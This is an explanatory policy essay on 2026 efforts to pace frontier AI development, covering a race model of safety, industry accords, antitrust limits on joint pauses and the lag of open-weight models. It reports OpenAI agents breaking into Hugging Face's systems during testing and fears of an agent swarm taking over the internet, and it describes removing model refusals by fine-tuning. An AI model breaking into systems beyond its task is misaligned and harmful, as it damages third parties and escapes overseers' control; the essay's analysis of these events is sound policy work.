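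An evaluator can raise the question but cannot stop the work. The outside reviewers in Anthropic's February policy cannot stop it either. They have 30 days to comment on a risk report and may finish after the company has decided, but they can publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies and to let the government block dangerous models.

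### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition affects safety. They imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

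*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. Its AI then works nine times out of ten, so its overall chance of success is 53.6 percent, up from 50 percent with complete safety. The other team has the same incentive to lower its safety.

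Teams stop cutting safety precautions when a further small cut, *ε*, no longer benefits them. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, the chance that the AI works, so the team gains *εs*. However, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds to the danger, so the team loses *ε*/2 on average. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 1/2.

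So half of these races end in disaster. Each team succeeds one time in four, although it would have succeeded one time in two if both had been careful. Neither team is reckless or mistaken about the risk. For any number of teams with no information about skill, the safety level is

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

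| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the table, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls when skill matters more (a larger *µ*), because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

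Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak cuts more corners to catch up. When everyone knows everything, the most skilled team always wins, and how careful it is depends on the size of its lead. At *e* = 1, its safety level equals the gap between its skill and the runner-up's, up to a maximum of 1. Similarly, one of Anthropic's two promises to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

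However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the lower half of the table shows. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

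The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of *µ* or *e* for AI companies. The race model also assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release one AI model after another, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although OpenAI had not won any race. The race model is more useful for showing which changes would help.

The model also needs care when applied to openness. In the model, the harm comes from teams knowing about skill, but evaluators and risk reports can also show how careful a company is, which its rivals would need to know before they could safely agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of such agreements. Their results would best support a risk report that describes a company's safeguards without revealing how far ahead it is, but in practice the two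 are hard to separate.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition need not make companies less careful. He defends a "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push its rivals to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

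In the race model, each unit of safety costs a team one unit of score. Amodei is in effect arguing that a careful company gets part of this back by attracting better staff and more customers. Armstrong and colleagues leave that out, but it is easy to add. Let *k* be the share of the cost that remains, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. When nobody knows any team's skill, the safety level becomes

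*s* = *µ* / (*ken*)

Suppose a third company joins the two in the worked example because it wants to make the race safer. If safety still costs the full amount (*k* = 1), its arrival raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. To bring the risk back to 50 percent, the newcomer has to cut the cost of safety by a third for all three companies (*k* = 2/3). If it cuts the cost further, Amodei is right that the world is safer with his company in it.

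There is good evidence that rivals copy some practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and some companies began screening for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such frameworks by law. All this would probably have happened more slowly if no company had gone first.

But most of these measures are easy compared with a long pause or security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. When Anthropic reached the hardest part of its own policy, it stopped making promises on its own and turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard, but only if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, and it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. The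 race to the top seems to work where safety measures are easy to adopt or attractive to recruits. Amodei's evidence about recruits is also his own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety work to fit in.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races. It tries to lead in capability so that it can pull its rivals toward better safety, but this also makes them develop capability faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz takes the second point as a reason not to try to lead. Amodei would answer that a leader has much more influence, but he doesn't say how much more, and the case for Anthropic's strategy depends on that.

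The restraints announced in November answer only part of Mowshowitz's objection. The 14-day wait should slow Anthropic's own use of AI to build more capable AI, but Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable." He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

Anthropic could well be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe. The race model allows for this, since the most careful team in a close race may take far fewer precautions than it would alone. Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the delay's direct effect, and the delay would be worth much more if other companies followed. Matching a six-week delay would require a substantial sacrifice, so if OpenAI or Google did it, that would be better evidence for the race to the top than many more published frameworks.

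## AI companies trying to slow down together, 2023 to 2026

A careful company can ask its rivals to agree in advance to slow down together, rather than wait for them to copy it. Berg's committee asked biologists to do this in 1974. The leading American AI companies are few enough to try it, and in September 2026 the heads of four of them said within a day of each other that they wanted a slower pace. By December they had agreed on safety checks but not on slowing down.

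### The 2017 principles and the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organized the 2017 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. The participants produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of attendees. One principle was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. The endorsers included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

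The AI principles did not name any work to stop or anyone to check compliance. The biologists' 1975 statement became interim rules the day after their meeting because the NIH funded their research. No funder turned the AI principles into rules.

In March 2023 the same institute made a much more specific request in an open letter, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and it wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not agree quickly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

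Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were asking others to stop, whereas Berg, Boyer and Cohen were giving up their own experiments. This difference explains the failure better than the length of the pause does, since six months is slightly shorter than the halt on gene splicing. The burden was also uneven, because OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while companies with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI, a rival to OpenAI, the same year.

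Amodei thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that nobody could say what to do with the extra months, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on the models themselves. But companies could have used the six months to work out how to verify a pause, which they still couldn't do in 2026.

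### From employees to chief executives

The idea came up again in the summer of 2026, this time from inside the companies. In an essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under the conditions Felstead quotes from the essay, several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, check on one another, and agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

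In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast afterward that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared.

Employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. It had 1,293 signatures two days later, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. The signers asked the US government to help develop tools to slow automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

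John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he signed the statement partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing the methods themselves without waiting for the government. Joliot's team lacked such common knowledge in 1939 because they could not tell how many physicists supported Weisskopf's cable. After July 2026, nobody at a leading AI company could think that only a few eccentrics wanted the option of slowing down, though they still could not know whether their rivals would slow down.

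Amodei published his essay on the morning of September 12. Two developments had persuaded him: AI was speeding up the work of building the next AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal with a persistence that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He defined pacing as continuing to train models while taking enough time to align and safeguard each one and to let outsiders confirm the result. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

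His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without the government's help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

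*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) shows how quickly the endorsements came. Musk, whose AI business had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

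Altman made one definite promise, to give independent evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered. Otherwise, the three men endorsed slowing down without saying how much slower their companies would go or when they would start. Two days later, President Trump dismissed the idea as a "sick conspiracy," according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a commentary on the episode. Trump had already objected that pacing would give China an advantage.

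### What kind of dilemma it is

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description could fit two different situations, which need different remedies.

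Suppose a company and its one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The illustrative numbers below show how much the company values each outcome.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

In a true prisoner's dilemma, the company does best by racing while its rival slows. Racing leaves it one unit better off whatever the rival does, so it will race even if evaluators confirm with certainty that the rival has stopped. It will slow down only if the penalty for racing is worth more than one unit.

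In an assurance game, the company would rather slow down if its rival does too. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better whenever *p* is more than one half. With five rivals, any one of whom can spoil the slowdown, the chance that all five slow has to be more than 50 percent. If they decide independently, each has to be about 87 percent likely to slow, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. Trustworthy evaluators could give companies that confidence without any penalty.

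Anthropic has said it would pause if others verifiably did, which describes an assurance game, and Amodei's plan accordingly puts evaluators first. But such a statement is easy to make before anyone can verify a pause. The companies also answer to investors, who may prefer that a company keep going while its rivals pause. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September announcements. A plan that relied only on evaluators would be risky, since nobody knows how the companies would behave once they could see that a rival had paused.

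### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

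The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
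3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

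The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to block a release. The auditor can report that a control has failed, but the company and its board still decide what to do with the model. The board committee could still be useful. At OpenAI, executives had set aside two employees' warnings about monitoring. Under the accord, an internal team and an outside auditor could both bypass those executives and report to the directors.

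Nvidia signed the accord and could have enforced it, because AI developers depend heavily on its chips, much as biologists in 1973 depended on Cohen's plasmid. A promise to sell chips only to companies that passed their audits would have given the accord a real penalty, but none of the four layers requires such a promise. Nvidia would have lost sales, and an agreement to refuse customers could have raised legal problems.

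The accord does not slow development either, since a company could pass all four checks and train models as fast as before. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." Both descriptions are accurate, but if the companies go no further, they will have promised better supervision without the slower development that was called for.

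### When competitors may agree to stop

Companies that agree to pause together may break the law, even if their intentions are sincere. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they will not consider any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell products.

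Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this law to a detailed proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, frontier models undergo tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

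| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |

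A pause would be more effective if the companies promised to pause, had to notify rivals, accepted verification and faced a penalty for cheating. These terms would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement. A pause without them would be the safest in court, but that kind of pause failed in 2023.

A safety defense might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. That difference seems important, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider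 the risk of years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

The federal government has offered little reassurance. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" rules, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

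The antitrust problem has three main remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance saying they would judge safety agreements by the rule of reason. They have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions raised AI safety. Congress could create a safe harbor, a legal exemption for collaboration that meets certain conditions. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests modeling it on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Or Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross a dangerous threshold. That would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

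Guidance would be the quickest of these to issue but would protect the companies least, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. A legal duty to stop would be the most effective, but Felstead considers it the least likely in the near future. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

Antitrust law gives the companies a good reason not to have signed a joint pause, but it does not explain why each has said so little about its own pace, since any company can lawfully slow down on its own.

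### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay, on November 30. Amodei names five principles, which Lifland and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quote in more detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents to the public.
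2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The law paces the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

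Amodei wants the government to be able to block companies from using a model internally as well as from releasing it commercially, through a defined procedure that prevents secretive or arbitrary decisions. This goes far beyond the accord. It would also cover the danger revealed by OpenAI's agents, which did their damage during testing rather than after release.

Lifland supports the power to block, although he expects endless disputes over how to use it while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He thinks the period should be longer, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. One clear advantage of a cap is that inspectors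 can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas. The best-known bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would instead set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. The government would learn much more about what companies are doing, but these requirements would not in themselves make any company wait.

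A similar dispute over local rules helped to defeat the recombinant DNA bills of 1977, and this bill faces other obstacles too. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that it is one of dozens of AI bills before Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the newly elected Congress want strict regulation, but that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a law that could make rivals slow down.

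### Rivals in China

The most common objection is that American restraint would let China take the lead. Amodei largely accepts this, and wrote in September that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. He also welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

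Lifland instead thinks that an international agreement is probably essential, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

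Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, American companies might gain a useful part of that time by slowing down on their own. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was finished. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. The objection about China counts against a long American slowdown, but only weakly against a delay of a few weeks, which would still leave most of a lead measured in months.

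### Who benefits from the rules

Sacks raised a different objection on the night of Amodei's September essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," in which companies shape their industry's rules to serve themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. It argues that the power to block models that fail safety tests would heavily burden developers who give their models away.

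There is some evidence for the suspicion. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies lobbied to make sure federal rules would also apply to rivals behind them, such as Meta and Musk's company. But companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown would ask for the same thing, since one careless developer can undo everyone else's restraint, so the lobbying alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

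Amodei replied to the charge in August that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of," as Fortune (2026) reported, and said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His own proposals differ on this point. The waiting period would burden the leaders most, because it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Mandatory testing would be easier for a company with billions in revenue and a large safety staff than for a small one. A law could reduce the small company's disadvantage by exempting small developers whose models are not near the frontier, as the FRONTIER Act's graduated requirements are meant to do.

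Sacks's dare was reasonable too, and Anthropic partly met it in November by delaying its next training run. Anthropic gave something up by doing so, which makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's essays as a maneuver against competitors.

### Whether company heads should decide

The writer Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but thinks they matter little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise any safety measure that gets in its way.

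Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors, and that a bank that defies them can face enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to offend a future employer. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

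The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November Amodei proposed giving the government a veto over his own company's models. Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But the evaluators now at work are there by invitation, and until a law prevents it, a company can choose them, limit what they see, or ask them to leave.

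Capron told the scientists at Asilomar that they were not competent to decide how much risk the public should bear. The same applies to the heads of AI companies, who have far more money at stake than the biologists did. But they can stop without waiting for someone else to decide, because a person who lacks the authority to impose a risk on others can still choose not to impose it. The biologists needed nobody's permission to stop in 1974. The public has a much stronger claim to decide when dangerous work should resume, and on what terms.

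### Compared with 1974

The closest similarity between the AI companies' efforts and the moratorium on recombinant DNA is who started them. In both cases, the people doing the work warned of the dangers, and the best-known among them publicly supported the warning. The means of enforcement are very different.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work to stop | Two named types of experiment | None that the companies have agreed on |
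| End of the halt | A meeting planned for the following February | No agreed start or end to a slowdown |
| Detecting a breach | Colleagues would see the published results | Outside evaluators, as far as a company lets them in |
| Cost of a breach | Colleagues' disapproval, and possibly trouble getting grants | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty under the accord |
| Reward for a breach | A paper that would reveal the breach | Customers, revenue and investors |
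| People outside the agreement | Very few, and they complied too | Chinese companies and many smaller developers |
| Legal obstacles | The scientists were not selling competing products | A joint pause may violate antitrust law |

Detection may be the easiest of these problems to solve. One biologist could have joined two pieces of DNA in private, but training a frontier model takes months, a large staff and an enormous number of chips. An evaluator inside the company would probably notice it. Improvements in training methods are harder to see, and a company could keep working on them during a pause. Anthropic has said it will do this on a smaller scale during its own delay.

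The rewards for breaking an agreement are a more serious difference. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium had to publish to gain much from it, but an AI company can profit from a better model without telling anyone how or when it was trained. Its customers have no reason to punish it for moving too fast, and its investors may reward it. Disapproval from other researchers, which Grace thinks was the main reason biologists complied in 1974, is unlikely to outweigh these rewards. A joint slowdown of more than a few weeks would probably need fines or a government veto.

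The AI companies could remove one difference between themselves and the biologists by specifying what they mean by slowing down. Any biologist who read Berg's short letter knew which experiments to put off. An equivalent letter from the companies would name the training runs they were deferring and the date they would meet to reconsider. Under present antitrust law, however, this is the kind of promise to one another that their lawyers would be most likely to block.

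## Open-weight models and the spread of AI across countries

Even a lawful agreement among the leading AI companies would not cover open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

Most people who use the best AI models do so by sending requests to computers run by a company such as Anthropic. Because the company keeps the model's weights rather than giving users a copy, it can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair failed safeguards, or withdraw the model.

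The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over who uses the model and how. People can copy the files, share them and run them on private computers, where the company cannot see what they do. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing.

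The safeguards can be weak even before anyone removes them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

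### Who is building advanced models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of ability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At least nine other companies build large models.

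| Position in late 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| At or near the frontier, weights kept private | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (United States) |
| Behind the leaders, best models mostly kept private | Meta and Elon Musk's AI business (United States) |
| Makers of large open-weight models | Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) in China; Mistral in France; Amazon (Ergo) and Thinking Machines (Inkling) in the United States |

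The groups overlap a little, since Google and OpenAI have also published the weights of smaller models. New open-weight models appear often. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists three launches or previews in a five-day period in July, from Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Next Web reported that Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1.

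The three leaders could easily confer, but the seven open-weight makers are spread over three countries, and none signed the White House accord. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because if one of them publishes a dangerous model, the caution of the other six makes no difference.

### How far behind the best open-weight models are

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days before its weights came out a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, which was 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

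Epoch AI uses a more lenient standard. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. An open-weight model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of simulations that allowed for measurement error. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

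AISI measured hacking ability separately, using 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but in the simulated attack it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, compared a later version, GLM-5.3, with closed models.

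| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

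The methods differ too much for small changes in the table to mean anything. AISI's two figures are the most comparable, and they show the gap in hacking ability narrowing. Its latest tests suggest the gap has since held steady. Overall, open-weight models have stayed three to six months behind closed ones for about three years, while both have become far more capable.

The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own private programming test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. None of these comparisons include the leading companies' unreleased models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number does not show which abilities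 the open-weight models lack.

### How long a withheld ability stays rare

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 allows a rough test of these figures. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks. AISI describes Mythos 5 as representing the frontier of closed models that month, so it was presumably at least as good as April's Mythos Preview. Kimi's weights came out in November, about seven months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release.

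But people outside Anthropic's chosen group also had access to hacking ability at this level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it has seen. OpenAI could at least monitor its customers, so for seven months this ability was rarely available without a company monitoring its use.

Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, so few people could run the model at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that could run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If hacking ability follows that trend, a model on a home computer could match Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Criminals do not have to wait, because they can rent larger computers. AISI estimated that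 one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A seven-month delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair software. AISI calls it preparation time for defenders. The delay is short compared with the four-year American nuclear monopoly, and a new one begins with every new model.

The estimate assumes that holding a model back does not slow the followers. Doing so could slow them if they train on the leading models' answers, a technique called distillation. In that case, a company that kept a model entirely to itself would gain more time than the measured gap implies.

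### Running costs and training costs

The cost of running (using) an AI model of a given ability, rather than training a new one, is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, so the same performance becomes roughly 13 times cheaper every year.

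*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. How fast the price falls depends heavily on the test. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

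Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. That may be true of sales, but lower prices do little to prevent misuse, since someone who wants to avoid monitoring will not switch to a monitored model just because it is cheaper.

Staying at the frontier, by contrast, costs more every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The figure covers serving customers as well as training models.

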